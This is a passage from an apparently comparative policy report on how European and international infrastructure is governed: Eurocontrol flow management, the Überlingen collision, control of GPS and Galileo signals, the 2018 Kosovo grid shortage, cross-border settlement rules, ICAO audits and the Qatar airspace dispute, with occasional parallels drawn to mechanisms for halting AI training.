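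Military needs were a main reason France and Britain had stayed out. The Maastricht states avoided this problem by starting with civil traffic and having military and civilian controllers work side by side for four decades before merging their work.

### How the Network Manager holds flights on the ground

Eurocontrol's second operating role covers nearly all of Europe. In 2011 the European Commission appointed it Network Manager, the body that balances traffic against the capacity of the control centres. Its staff in Brussels regulate when flights take off, because waiting at the gate is safer and cheaper than circling outside a full sector. They do not talk to pilots or keep aircraft apart.

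Airlines send their flight plans to the Network Manager, whose computers work out when each flight will reach each sector. If a national centre expects more flights than its controllers can handle, it asks for a restriction, say 30 aircraft an hour. The system then creates one place every two minutes and fills the places in the order in which the flights would have arrived. Each flight's take-off time moves by the same amount as its arrival at the sector:

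new take-off time = planned take-off time + (allotted time at the sector − expected time at the sector)

A flight due to take off at 10:00 and reach the sector at 10:40 might be given a place at 10:55. It must then take off at 10:15, or at most five minutes before or ten minutes after. If 40 flights are due at equal intervals within an hour, one every 1.5 minutes, and the sector accepts one every two minutes, each flight waits half a minute longer than the one before it, and the fortieth waits 19.5 minutes. A flight that crosses several overloaded sectors is given the longest of their delays. Places are assigned in the order flights would have reached the sector, so an airline can't get an earlier place by filing its flight plan early.

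These slots bind airlines and airports. A 2010 EU regulation requires controllers at the departure airport to hold back a flight that has missed its slot. National law can also give the system force, as in Ireland, where the *Aviation Act 2006* empowers the minister to make regulations that give effect to common European flow management.

The Network Manager has much less power over the control centres. Each centre declares how many aircraft it can take, and its own management decides how many controllers to employ and how many sectors to open. When controllers in France strike, the Network Manager can spread the delay fairly and suggest routes around the country, but it cannot send in replacements. It can only ration the capacity that the centres provide, so a country that employs too few controllers delays everyone who flies through its airspace.

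### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died, many of them children. The aircraft were in German airspace, but the Swiss company Skyguide, which had long handled traffic in that area, was controlling them from Zurich.

Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation reported in May 2004 that one controller in Zurich was working at two desks while a colleague rested, a practice that Skyguide's management had tolerated for years. It also found that maintenance had disabled the radar's visual collision warning and the main telephone lines. German controllers at Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own screens and tried to phone Zurich, but could not get through.

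Both aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet. Forty-three seconds before the collision, the Zurich controller told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance devices on both aircraft, which exchange signals so that their instructions are opposite, issued an instruction to climb to the Tupolev and an instruction to descend to the Boeing. The Boeing's crew followed their device's instruction and descended. The Tupolev's crew also descended, because they obeyed the controller, who repeated his order without knowing what instructions the devices had issued.

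Either order would have worked if both crews had followed the same source. The investigators found that international rules, the device manufacturer's instructions and the airlines' procedures were incomplete and partly contradictory on whether to follow the controller or the device. The danger was already known from January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction instead of its device's. Japan had asked the UN's aviation organisation, ICAO, to act.

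In November 2003, ICAO made it explicit that a pilot must follow the device even if a controller orders the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre against it. Once a pilot reports such a manoeuvre, the controller must not instruct that aircraft to change its path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. The device has priority because it measures the other aircraft's position about once a second and coordinates directly with that aircraft's device, while the controller's radar updates more slowly and the controller has to speak to each crew in turn. Europe's grid operators feared the same kind of confusion when they opposed binding orders from regional centres. Aviation addressed it by giving one source priority for less than a minute, in a situation that instruments can recognise.

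The collision also showed the risk of delegating air traffic control without a proper legal basis. The Tupolev's owner, Bashkirian Airlines, sued Germany, and in July 2006 the regional court in Konstanz ruled that Germany was liable for Skyguide's mistakes. The court held that air traffic control was a sovereign task under the German constitution, that Germany had never validly transferred it to Switzerland, and that arrangements between the two countries' service providers could not replace a treaty. Germany appealed, and in 2009 it amended its constitution to allow foreign providers to do this work. The parties settled in 2013, before a higher court had decided the question. The Maastricht states had already dealt with liability by treaty before the Konstanz ruling.

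### Mergers that failed

In 1997 eight states, from Italy to Slovakia, agreed to have Eurocontrol control their upper airspace from a new centre near Vienna, like the one at Maastricht. The new centre never opened. Most of these states had modern national centres or were building them, and a common centre would have taken over much of the national centres' work. Seven of the eight later settled for a form of cooperation that left every national centre in place.

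Sweden and Denmark tried a lighter merger in 2012, when their national providers founded a joint company to manage three control centres, in Copenhagen, Malmö and Stockholm. According to CANSO, the parents kept the equipment and lent the company their controllers on unchanged terms, and it employed only its senior managers directly. The company harmonised safety management and saved money on items such as insurance. In 2019 the parents decided to dissolve it and took the operations back. This was far easier for them than it would be for a Maastricht state, because they had never given up the staff or the equipment.

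The European Union tried the same on a larger scale. It required its members to organise their airspace into functional airspace blocks by December 2012. These were groups of countries that would plan and run services according to traffic instead of borders. The four Maastricht states formed one of the nine blocks with France and Switzerland under a treaty of December 2010, Tractatenblad's *Verdrag betreffende de oprichting van het functioneel luchtruimblok „Europe Central”* (2011). In 2017 the European Court of Auditors concluded in *Single European Sky: a changed culture but not a single sky* that the blocks had not overcome the fragmentation of Europe's airspace. Governments had set up committees and joint projects, but the national providers kept running their own centres, and the auditors advised the Commission to look for other ways to reduce fragmentation.

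Common providers have done better where states had less to give up. Central American governments founded COCESNA in 1960, and CANSO credits it with preventing the region's airspace from being split into small national blocks. Its area has grown since, and Belize joined in 1996. In Europe, a merger would threaten existing jobs, revenue and control rooms, and governments often own the providers that would lose them.

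After more than a decade of negotiation, the EU dropped the obligation to form blocks in its October 2024 reform. States may still merge services across borders.

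## Who can change or switch off a satellite navigation system

The governments that own Galileo can jointly order its operator to alter or withhold the signal, while a single government has that power over GPS. Galileo's joint control is the closest parallel in the three infrastructures to the power to halt AI development that many proposals would create.

### How operators make a signal, and how they can spoil it

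Besides the message with its time and orbit, each navigation satellite broadcasts a ranging code, a long sequence of plus and minus ones that looks random. A receiver has its own copy of the code and slides it along the incoming signal until the two line up. For each possible delay τ it computes

match(τ) = (1/*N*) · Σ *r*ₖ · *q*(*t*ₖ − τ)

where *r*ₖ is the *k*-th of *N* measurements of the incoming radio signal, taken at time *t*ₖ, and *q* is the code. At a wrong delay the products are negative about as often as positive, and the sum stays close to zero. At the right delay they add up, so the receiver can find a signal far weaker than the surrounding noise. That delay gives the distance to the satellite.

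The codes of the open signals are public, so anyone can build a receiver for them. To restrict a signal, the operator generates its code with a secret key. A receiver without the key has no copy of the code to match against the signal, so it can't pick the signal out of the noise.

The operator can degrade an open signal by falsifying the satellites' clocks or orbit data. A clock shift has to differ from satellite to satellite, because a receiver would treat a shift common to all of them as an error in its own clock and still calculate the right position. The operator can also withhold the signal by switching off the transmitters or marking the satellites as unusable in the messages they broadcast.

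All of these measures are hard to limit to one area. A GPS satellite is visible from more than a third of the Earth's surface, so an operator that degrades its open signal also harms its own citizens. To deny navigation to an enemy in one area, armed forces therefore jam the open signal near the ground and use their own encrypted one. This works only if the two signals are far enough apart in frequency, and the United States and the EU reached an agreement on this in 2004.

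### GPS under one government

Until May 2000 the United States deliberately degraded the open GPS signal, a practice called Selective Availability. Civilian positions could be wrong by up to 100 metres, while military receivers with the right keys could remove the error. The US government's account, *Selective Availability*, confirms that the measure could only be applied worldwide.

The deliberate errors could also be corrected from the ground. Suppose a ground station knows from a survey that it is 21,000,000 metres from a satellite, but the signal gives 21,000,080. The station can broadcast a correction of minus 80 metres, and every ship nearby can apply it. The US Coast Guard ran such a service, correcting errors that another part of the government had introduced.

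President Bill Clinton stopped the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals at midnight on 1 May 2000, having promised in 1996 to do so by 2006. Clinton's *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000) explains that he acted on the defence secretary's recommendation, after other US departments and the intelligence director had given their views. Civilian positions would become up to ten times more accurate. The change had little effect on security because the armed forces had shown that they could deny the signal region by region instead. The statement mentions no consultation with foreign governments, although users around the world stood to gain.

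The current policy dates from January 2021. Trump's *Memorandum on Space Policy Directive 7* (2021) commits the United States to provide GPS worldwide, continuously and without user fees, and to keep Selective Availability off. It also requires the government to improve its means of denying GPS to hostile users, without "unduly disrupting" civilian use outside the area of operations. The defence secretary is responsible for running the system. A committee led by the deputy secretaries of defence and transportation coordinates policy but can only make recommendations. Allied forces may use the military signal on terms set by the United States.

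Nobody outside the US government can enforce these commitments, because the directive expressly creates no legal rights against the United States. It replaced a directive from 2004, and a later president can replace it in the same way. The government's 2007 decision to buy its next generation of satellites, GPS III, without the equipment for Selective Availability gives foreign users somewhat firmer protection. A president could not bring the practice back on those satellites by signing an order, but the government can still jam the signal or switch it off.

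### Who does what in Galileo

European governments built Galileo partly to avoid depending on another state's decisions. They put an EU agency in charge of everyday operation but let each state choose its own users of the encrypted signal. A single official can order interference with the service for a few weeks at most, and anything longer requires all the governments to agree.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/696* (2021) is the legal basis for the programme. The European Commission has overall responsibility, including for security. The EU Agency for the Space Programme (EUSPA) provides the service and runs the Galileo Security Monitoring Centre, which watches for threats and passes on security instructions. The European Space Agency (ESA), which is not an EU body and has members outside the Union, develops the satellites and ground systems. The member states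 fund the programme through the EU budget, oversee the Commission's work through committees, and protect the ground stations on their territory.

Private companies do much of the practical work. In 2019 Spaceopal ran Galileo day to day, having won a tender from EUSPA's predecessor, the European GNSS Agency (GSA). ds9a.nl's *The State of Galileo as seen by an outsider* describes the GSA at the time as mainly a purchasing and contracting body.

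### The outage of July 2019

Galileo's navigation and timing services failed on 10 July 2019, during an upgrade of the ground systems. The European Parliament put the interruption at six days. The satellites kept transmitting, but a fault on the ground disrupted the calculation of time and orbit predictions, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Initial Services have now been restored*. Without fresh predictions, receivers could no longer calculate reliable positions from the signals. Galileo has two control centres, at Fucino in Italy and Oberpfaffenhofen in Germany, but the fault affected equipment at both, the German aerospace centre DLR (2019) reported.

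That November, an independent inquiry board told the Commission that staff had mishandled equipment installed temporarily for the upgrade and that other equipment was badly installed (de Selding, *Galileo July outage caused by ‘mishandling & improper installation of equipment’*). It is less clear whose staff they were. Spaceopal's *July Galileo Service Incident Inquiry Board Results* (2019) reports that the inquiry assigned the company no responsibility, but adds that the Commission had not shared the detailed analysis.

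The board also criticised the chain of command. Hansens's *Governance of European Galileo programme on radar of an independent Inquiry Board* cites its verdict that there were "too many cooks in the kitchen". According to an unnamed source in the article, when a problem arose, the GSA called ESA, which asked the Commission for permission, though the Commission did not necessarily have the expertise to judge. ESA then consulted its engineers before the GSA could act. ESA's director of navigation, Paul Verhoef, largely agreed, admitting in Agence Europe's *Thierry Breton intends to put governance of Galileo programme back in order* to some "panic" and a lack of precision about "who was doing what".

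The same arrangement also hurt communication with users. Only the Commission could speak about the failure, and Inside GNSS's *Brussels View* complains that neither the GSA nor ESA could add to the Commission's prepared statements. The official performance targets put little pressure on anyone either. Galileo could be down for 6.9 days in any 30 and still meet its published minimum, according to berthub.eu's *The July Galileo Outage*.

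Divided command did not cause the outage, and nobody has published an estimate of how much longer it made the outage last. DLR, whose subsidiary co-owned Spaceopal, blamed the delay on the system's complexity and the time needed to trace how the faults were connected. The board still wanted the GSA, as the service provider, to have "full autonomy and authority" over anything that affected the service. Hansens's source said some in the Commission disliked the idea of losing control.

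The 2021 regulation turned the GSA into EUSPA and gave it more tasks, but the Commission kept overall responsibility. In December 2026, EU governments agreed on a negotiating position for a new regulation on the agency, which an Irish minister said would give it "a stronger mandate". The Brussels Times' *EU aims to bolster space agency with new powers and threat response* (2026) reports that the agency's board would have to adopt a plan for keeping services running in a crisis. The European Parliament has yet to deliberate on the proposal.

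### Who may use the encrypted signal

Galileo's Public Regulated Service (PRS) is an encrypted signal for government-authorised users, meant to keep working in a crisis, when other services may fail. Typical users are the police, border guards and civil protection authorities, according to the European Parliament's *Global navigation satellite system (GNSS)* (2011).

The European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 1104/2011/EU* (2011) gives every member state, the Council, the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service a right to "unlimited and uninterrupted access" to the PRS worldwide. Each member state decides whether to use the PRS, who may use it and for what purposes, including military ones. Countries outside the Union need two agreements with it, one on protecting classified information and one on the terms of access. China, an early partner in Galileo, and Britain after Brexit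 both ended up without access.

A state that uses the PRS must set up a national authority to manage it, at its own expense. If Finland wants to equip its border guards, the Finnish authority places them in a user group, sets their access rights, obtains the keys from the Galileo Security Monitoring Centre and distributes them. It is also responsible for the security of the receivers. Other governments have no say in whether Finnish border guards get the service. Europalov's *Sikkerhetskrav for adgang til satellittnavigasjonssystemet Galileo* (2024) contains a draft decision citing a further rule that the authority must ensure each user receives only the keys needed for its duties.

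This freedom has limits because one country's carelessness, such as leaking a key or letting a receiver fall into the wrong hands, may endanger users in other countries. The Commission sets common minimum standards for handling keys, managing receivers and reporting interference. Manufacturers need authorisation from a joint body, the Security Accreditation Board, which can withdraw it at any time if they break the rules. National authorities must review each authorisation at least every five years.

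The Commission checks compliance through audits and inspections, with help from the member states and the agency, and the national authorities report to it every three years. If an authority falls short, the Commission can issue a recommendation, and the authority has three months to comply or agree on changes with the Commission. If it does neither, the Commission informs the European Parliament and the Council and proposes measures. The decision does not allow the Commission to cut off a state's keys on its own, so a government that ignores the standards faces mostly political pressure, unless the matter becomes a security threat and the emergency procedure applies.

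### The emergency chain

If an enemy uses Galileo's open signal to guide missiles at a member state, or hackers break into a control centre, the decision becomes one of foreign and security policy, and a separate chain of command replaces ordinary management by the Commission and the agency. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision on the security of systems and services* (2021), known as Decision (CFSP) 2021/698, set out that chain of command. It covered threats arising from the use of the system as well as threats to the system itself. Governments revised the rules in a new decision adopted on 28 September 2026, which the Council of the EU's *Council strengthens EU space threat response architecture* (2026) presents as a response to growing hostile behaviour in space. A July draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise proposal for a Council Decision* (2026), provided for the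 repeal of the 2021 decision.

Under the 2021 procedure, anyone in the system who learned of a threat had to inform the High Representative, the EU's foreign policy chief, who then informed the Council, where the member states' governments meet. The High Representative also proposed instructions for the agency, with an assessment of their effects. The agency and the Commission advised on those effects but had no vote. Article 3 required the Council to decide unanimously, so any one of the 27 governments could block an order to degrade or withhold the signal by voting against it.

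Unanimity among 27 governments takes time, but according to the decision's preamble, a response may be needed within hours. Article 4 therefore allowed the High Representative to act alone and issue "provisional instructions" directly to the agency if the situation could not wait for the Council. The High Representative had to inform the Council and the Commission immediately, and the Council then had to confirm, change or revoke the instructions as soon as possible. If the Council did nothing, the instructions expired after four weeks.

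Article 4 did not specify how many votes the Council needed for this review. If the usual unanimity of EU foreign policy applied, a single government could stop the Council from either revoking or confirming the order. If the Council was divided, the order would have stayed in force for up to four weeks and then lapsed, unless the High Representative withdrew it earlier. The article did not forbid issuing the same order again. Returning to normal service is a sensible default for navigation, since so many people depend on the signal. Automatic expiry would need more thought for an order to halt an AI training run, because the danger might be just as great after four weeks.

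Governments could also make some decisions in advance. Article 5 allowed for predefined instructions, which a committee of national ambassadors had to approve. In a foreseeable emergency, the High Representative could choose from prepared orders whose consequences experts had already studied. The EU's diplomatic service keeps duty officers available around the clock, according to EEAS's *Space*. *MD PSD speech to Space Symposium* (von Seherr-Thoss, 2024) describes how these officers bring together a crisis staff that connects the political decision-makers with the technicians who monitor Galileo.

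The 2021 decision also required an annual exercise. In March 2024, participants from the monitoring centre up to the High Representative and the Council practised responding to simulated attacks on EU satellites. This was the sixth such exercise, according to EEAS's *Space* (2024). Ambassadors also discussed how to establish who was behind an attack, and when an attack would be serious enough to trigger the EU's mutual assistance clause.

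The procedure is better suited to outside threats than to a threat from a member. If a member government were leaking PRS keys, the Council could in principle order the agency to stop supplying that government, since the PRS rules leave room for emergency measures. But the member could vote on the order and block it. Only the High Representative could cut off the member without its consent, and only for four weeks at a time.

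## How breaches are detected and paid for

When a grid operator draws power that nobody has arranged to buy, the meters on its cross-border lines record it, and the day's accounts are normally ready the next working day. Breaches are therefore easier to detect than to correct. In early 2018, Europe's operators knew which area was short of power, but the shortage lasted at least seven weeks, other operators helped make up the energy, and a lasting solution took until December 2020.

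### The shortage in Kosovo

Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in 2008, and Serbia does not recognise it. Kosovo's grid operator, KOSTT, ran the lines there, but the rest of Europe still treated the territory as part of the area controlled by the Serbian operator, EMS. In four mainly Serb municipalities in the north, nobody had billed customers for electricity since 1999.

The Constitutional Court of Kosovo's *Judgment in Case no. KO93/21* (2022) describes how this became a European problem. From 2012, the regulator added 3.5 per cent to electricity bills in the rest of Kosovo to pay for the north's electricity. A court suspended the surcharge in September 2017, after Kosovo's ombudsperson objected, and the regulator cut off the revenue at the end of November. KOSTT then failed to buy enough power for the north, and from 2 December the north's consumption counted as Kosovo deviating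 from its schedule.

On 6 March 2018, ENTSO-E (2018) announced that the frequency of the continental European grid had been slightly low since mid-January. The system was missing 113 gigawatt hours (GWh) of energy, and clocks that keep time by the grid were running nearly six minutes late. Nothing similar had ever happened there, and ENTSO-E left open who would make up for the loss.

The Serbian operator, EMS (2018), replied the next day, confirming the 113 GWh but accusing KOSTT of withdrawing power without authorisation and neglecting its duty to balance its own part of the area. EMS also acknowledged that it was in charge of balancing the whole area, including Kosovo. According to Balkan Green Energy News (2018), KOSTT's deputy director, Kadri Kadriu, did not deny the imbalance but blamed it on the north, where some 40,000 Serbs refused to pay bills to Kosovo's authorities. He said KOSTT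 had to treat the power it sent there as a loss.

### How a small shortage cost six minutes

The 113 GWh went missing over about 50 days, so the average shortage was

113,000 MWh / (50 × 24 h) ≈ 94 MW

This is less than a third of the 300 MW power station in the earlier example, but the shortage continued for weeks.

The clocks that ran late have no quartz crystal. They count the cycles of the current and advance one second after every 50. Losing six minutes, or 360 seconds, in 50 days (4,320,000 seconds) implies a mean frequency of

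50 Hz × (1 − 360 / 4,320,000) ≈ 49.996 Hz

ENTSO-E gave the same figure. A drop this small is harmless in itself, since equipment disconnects automatically only at 47.5 Hz, and Swissgrid's *Frequency deviation in continental European grid leads to grid time deviations* reports no significant effect on the security of supply. The public noticed only because the lost cycles accumulated and made the clocks run slow.

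The energy and the lost time are consistent with each other. Dividing 94 MW by the drop of 0.0042 Hz gives a total *K* of about 22,600 MW/Hz, which is plausible for continental Europe. The automatic reserves alone account for 15,000 MW/Hz of this, because they provide 3,000 MW when fully active at a deviation of 0.2 Hz.

To correct the clocks, the operators had to run the grid slightly fast. At 50.01 Hz, a clock gains

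86,400 s × 0.01 / 50 ≈ 17 seconds a day

and recovers six minutes in about 21 days. With the same *K*, holding the frequency 0.01 Hz high takes about 226 MW of extra power, which over 500 hours comes to 113 GWh again.

The actual repair closely matched this calculation. EMS said the withdrawals ended on 3 March, while an ENTSO-E spokeswoman quoted in NPR's *A Political Dispute Puts A Wrinkle In Time* (2018) said 6 March. Over the month, the continental operators together fed in more energy and kept the average frequency at 50.01 Hz. In early April, ENTSO-E announced that the clocks were back on time.

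The announcement credits the operators collectively and doesn't mention any repayment by KOSTT or EMS. Operators usually correct grid time by raising the target frequency in every area's controller, which requires each area to generate extra power in proportion to its *K*. If the target rises by 0.01 Hz, an area with a *K* of 2,000 MW/Hz must supply an extra 20 MW, even if it had no part in the shortage.

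### Why the shortage came back

KOSTT still had no lasting source of money for the north. Kosovo's government had granted it €1 million on 5 March, the day before ENTSO-E went public. At an assumed wholesale price of €40 per megawatt hour, the grant would buy 25,000 MWh, enough to cover the average shortage for 11 days.

The deviation started again on 6 July. This time a correction programme began automatically once grid time was 60 seconds off, which kept the clocks from falling far behind. In ANSA's *Again delays for Europe clocks due to Serbia-Kosovo dispute*, ENTSO-E spokeswoman Claire Camus said that KOSTT was taking more power than it fed in, but that EMS was responsible for balancing the area and had not done so. ENTSO-E warned of possible sanctions, in particular against Serbia, although the missing power was going to Kosovo.

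Metering had identified the area, but responsibility within it was split. EMS had to answer to the other operators for a territory where KOSTT ran the grid. KOSTT had no independent standing among the continental operators and no money to buy the power.

The two sides had agreed on a solution five years earlier. Under UN Peacemaker's *Arrangements regarding energy* (2013), the operators had three months to sign an agreement on their relations, and EMS was to support KOSTT's membership of ENTSO-E. A new company, Elektrosever, was to supply the north under Kosovo's laws. KOSTT signed a connection agreement with ENTSO-E in 2015, but a dispute about Kosovo's status held it up. Kosovo first had to license Elektrosever. Dialogue Info's *Energy* recounts that Kosovo's business registry rejected the company's applications because the company's statute did not make clear that it would operate in Kosovo.

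In November 2018 the continental operators voted on a temporary solution. ENTSO-E's *Frequency deviations in Continental Europe* (2018) reports broad support, although the members did not approve the draft operating principles. According to EMS's *Voting in ENTSO-E* (2018), the proposal did not win a majority.

### The 2020 agreement and who paid

In April 2020 the operators approved a new connection agreement by 22 votes to 3, with 4 abstentions. From 14 December 2020, KOSTT, Kosovo's grid operator, ran its own control area in a joint block with Albania, outside the Serbian operator's area. The other operators could then calculate Kosovo's error separately and hold KOSTT responsible for it. If a party breaks the agreement through negligence, intent or fraud, Article 13 entitles the others to claim compensation for direct damage.

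KOSTT also gained income. It was expected to earn €4–8 million a year from managing capacity on cross-border lines, and up to another €1 million from transit (Kosovo's Ministry of Economy and Environment, *Minister Blerim Kuçi received the Chief Executive Officer of KOSTT, Ilir Shala*, 2020).

The agreement did not get customers in the north to pay, so the cost moved from Europe's operators to Kosovo's public funds. Prishtina Insight's *Kosovo Allocates 40 Million Euros for Serbs’ Unpaid Electricity* is the source for the last payment in the table.

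| Period | Who covered the north's consumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2017 | Other customers in Kosovo | 3.5 per cent on their bills |
| January–March 2018 | The other continental operators, collectively | 113 GWh |
| March 2018 | Kosovo's government | €1 million |
| 2020 | Kosovo's state budget | €10 million |
| 2021 | KOSTT, from retained profits | €8.2 million |
| August 2022 | Kosovo's government | €40 million |

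Thirteen members of parliament challenged the 2021 payment, arguing that it discriminated against people who paid their bills, but the Constitutional Court upheld the parliamentary act behind it. The sums grew largely because power became more expensive. In April 2021 KOSTT asked for about €11 million to cover the rest of the year, but it later put the north's debt for 2021 at €40 million. Elektrosever began billing customers in the north in early 2024.

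In 2018 KOSTT drew power from the rest of Europe for weeks to cover a shortage, but in January 2026 it twice cut supply to its own customers instead. The first time was on 13 January, when it could not balance its area after a unit at the Kosovo B power station had failed the day before. The second was on 20 January, when the country's main supplier ordered about 26 per cent less energy than customers needed, which left an average imbalance of some 211 MW, according to Euronews Albania's *KOSTT*. This was more than twice the average shortage of 2018. Telegrafi's *Kosovo B's problems cause imbalances, KOSTT under European pressure* (2026) quotes ENTSO-E as confirming that the connection agreement allows a financial penalty, but nobody had announced one.

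### From returning energy to paying for it

Until May 2021, operators settled their deviations in kind. Under ENTSO-E's *Policy on Accounting and Settlement*, they added up each area's deviation from Monday to Sunday, and the area returned the energy over seven days from the following Thursday. An area that had taken 16,800 MWh too much would export an extra 100 MW on average for a week. Operators kept separate accounts for cheap and expensive hours so that no area could take energy at the evening peak and return it at night.

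Operators had used repayment in kind since 1958. It suits accidental deviations, which average out over time, but not an area that is always short of power, because it has no surplus to return. Repayment in kind also hides the cost of an imbalance, since energy may be worth more when an area takes it than when the area returns it, as the trade site Serbia Energy points out.

An EU regulation of 2017 required a change to payment in money, which took effect on 1 June 2021. It is the subject of a paper by Kleinekorte, Kasper and colleagues, in *New Settlement Procedure for Unintended Exchange in Continental Europe*, most of whom work for Amprion, the German operator that runs one of the two coordination centres. Main and check meters at both ends of every cross-border line measure the flow. For each quarter of an hour, the calculation is

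unintended exchange = metered exchange − scheduled exchange − balancing exchange − automatic help − ramping

Exports again count as positive. Balancing exchange is what operators trade through the common platforms. Automatic help is the contribution that an area's reserves should make at the measured frequency, which is −*K* · Δ*f* multiplied by a quarter of an hour. Ramping corrects for the ten minutes that power stations take to move from one schedule to the next, and its price is zero because it evens out over time.

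Every area pays or receives the same price for unintended exchange and automatic help. The starting point, *P*, is an average of the day-ahead market prices across the continent, in which areas with larger exchanges count for more. Once all operators have joined the balancing platforms, they intend to use balancing prices instead. The frequency then changes the price:

- within 20 millihertz (mHz) of the target: price = *P*
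- more than 20 mHz too low: price = *P* + 2 · (*d* − 20)
- more than 20 mHz too high: price = *P* − 2 · (*d* − 20)

Here *d* is the size of the average deviation in mHz, counted up to 100, and prices are in euros per MWh. Suppose *P* is €80 and an area takes 100 MW too much for a quarter of an hour, or 25 MWh:

| Average frequency | Price per MWh | The area pays |
|---|---|---|
| 49.99 Hz | €80 | €2,000 |
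| 49.95 Hz | €140 | €3,500 |
| 49.90 Hz or lower | €240 | €6,000 |
| 50.05 Hz | €20 | €500 |

Taking power costs most when the grid is short and least when it has a surplus, because withdrawing power during a surplus helps restore the balance. The money goes to the areas that exported power, including those whose automatic reserves helped, and all payments and receipts add up to zero.

The surcharge would have had little effect in 2018. The average deviation then was about 4 mHz, well inside the 20 mHz band, although some quarter-hours would have fallen outside it. At the €40 assumed earlier, 113 GWh would have cost the area about €4.5 million, roughly what the power would have cost on the market. The new rule would have compensated the other operators but hardly punished the breach. It penalises taking power in an emergency much more than a slow, steady drain, which the other operators still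 have to stop through contracts and pressure.

The rule was first tested within months. Kleinekorte and colleagues report that in October and December 2021 two unnamed areas owed such large payments that the other operators examined the causes and urged them to improve. ENTSO-E's *Frequency deviations in the Continental Europe electricity system* (2021) traced that December's deviations mainly to south-eastern Europe, where local generation did not cover demand. The price did not prevent the shortages, but it immediately showed how much they cost.

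### Safety audits and declared differences in aviation

Aviation has no equivalent of the grid's frequency, because no instrument shows whether a government supervises its airlines properly. Verifying an AI agreement would pose a similar problem. The Chicago Convention relies first on states to report on themselves. Under Article 38, a state that finds it impracticable to follow an international standard must immediately notify ICAO of how its own practice differs. When ICAO amends a standard, a state that will not adapt its rules has 60 days to give notice, and ICAO informs the other members.

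The United States, for example, gives pilots air pressure in inches of mercury instead of the international unit, the hectopascal. Foreign crews who know this can set their altimeters correctly. A state does not need permission to differ, but other states have to recognise its pilot licences and airworthiness certificates only if its requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards. Many states report differences late or not at all, so a state that has declared none may still be breaking the rules.

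ICAO therefore began regular audits of all its members in 1999. Its auditors examine the government's oversight of aviation, including its laws, its inspectors and the way it licenses airlines, and leave the inspection of individual aircraft to national authorities. They work through a standard list of several hundred questions, and the state's score is

effective implementation = satisfactory answers / applicable questions × 100

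A state with 600 satisfactory answers to 800 applicable questions scores 75 per cent. It must then submit a plan to correct the failures. ICAO at first kept the full results confidential, but in 2006 the heads of national aviation authorities agreed to make results public, and the scores now appear on ICAO's website. An average can hide a dangerous gap, so ICAO separately flags any "significant safety concern", first to other governments and then, if the state does not resolve it in time, to the public.

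ICAO cannot fine a state or ground its airlines. Pressure to comply comes from other governments. In January 2015, ICAO auditors found serious faults in how Thailand certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights that spring, before ICAO published its warning in June. In December the United States, which runs its own assessments, downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which barred Thai airlines from starting new US services. Thailand set up a new aviation authority and re-examined its airlines. ICAO lifted its warning in October 2017, but the United States did not restore the higher rating until April 2025.

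## How disputes between members are settled

Governments and operators have taken disputes over shared infrastructure to a council of states, to a regulatory agency and into negotiations. Courts can review the decisions of the council and the agency, and cases before both bodies took years. Airlines and power traders could not wait that long, so the rules that applied in the meantime mattered a great deal.

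| Dispute | Time taken | Service in the meantime | What compelled the loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure of airspace to Qatar, 2017 | 43 months, ended by a political deal | Continued on longer routes | No ruling on the closure itself |
| Shooting down of flight MH17 | 39 months from complaint to decision; appeal pending | Not at issue | Nothing so far |
| Power trade across borders in central Europe | 79 months to the second court defeat of the EU agency | Continued under the contested method | EU law, which obliges the agency to replace an annulled decision |
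| GPS and Galileo signals | Almost five years from negotiating mandate to signature | GPS continued; Galileo had no satellites yet | Nothing legal; each side could spoil the other's signal |

### Qatar and its neighbours

On 5 June 2017, Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates broke off relations with Qatar, which they accused of supporting terrorism and meddling in their affairs. They also barred Qatari-registered aircraft from their airports and airspace. Qatar had delegated air traffic services over its territory to Bahrain, whose flight information region surrounded Qatar, so a Qatar Airways flight could not leave the country without passing through airspace that Bahrain managed.

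But Bahrain was not sovereign over all of that airspace. A state may make the law above its land and territorial sea, but over the high seas it only provides air traffic services to everyone who flies there. The first notices to pilots did not make this distinction clear. After ICAO's regional office in Cairo stepped in, the states clarified that the ban applied only above their own territory. This left Qatar a way out over the Gulf, but few usable routes.

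ICAO staff worked on the routes with all the governments involved. Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates considered Qatar's proposals for more routes over the high seas at a meeting in Cairo on 6 July, according to an ICAO paper reprinted in their *Memorial of the Kingdom of Bahrain, the Arab Republic of Egypt* (2018). Egypt accepted one route in principle. The Emirates accepted the routes proposed to them on conditions and could open them within 48 hours of a final agreement. Bahrain turned down additional routes into Doha because of "operational challenges", but offered to improve the existing ones. Three days later ICAO officials were in Doha to work out the details with Iran, Oman and Qatar, since some of the routes crossed airspace under Iranian control.

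ICAO's governing Council met on 31 July. Reuters (2017) reported afterwards that Qatar Airways expected to get three routes over international waters in early August. Qatar's Ministry of Transport and Communications claimed that the four states had given way just before the meeting to avoid condemnation. A Saudi official quoted in Saudi Gazette (2017) stressed that the routes were temporary and that Saudi airspace remained closed to Qatari aircraft.

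Qatar also wanted a ruling that the closures were illegal. Article 84 of the Chicago Convention lets any state in a dispute about the convention ask the Council to decide it if negotiation fails. The loser can appeal to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) or to an arbitral tribunal that both sides accept. Qatar filed its complaint on 30 October 2017, after ICAO returned an earlier version for correction.

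The four states tried to stop the case before it reached the main question. The ICJ's *Appeal relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council under Article 84* (2020) sets out their two objections. First, they described the closures as countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may take in response to another state's breach. They argued that to judge the closures, the Council would have to decide whether Qatar had supported terrorism, which had nothing to do with aviation. Second, they argued that Qatar had never seriously tried to negotiate.

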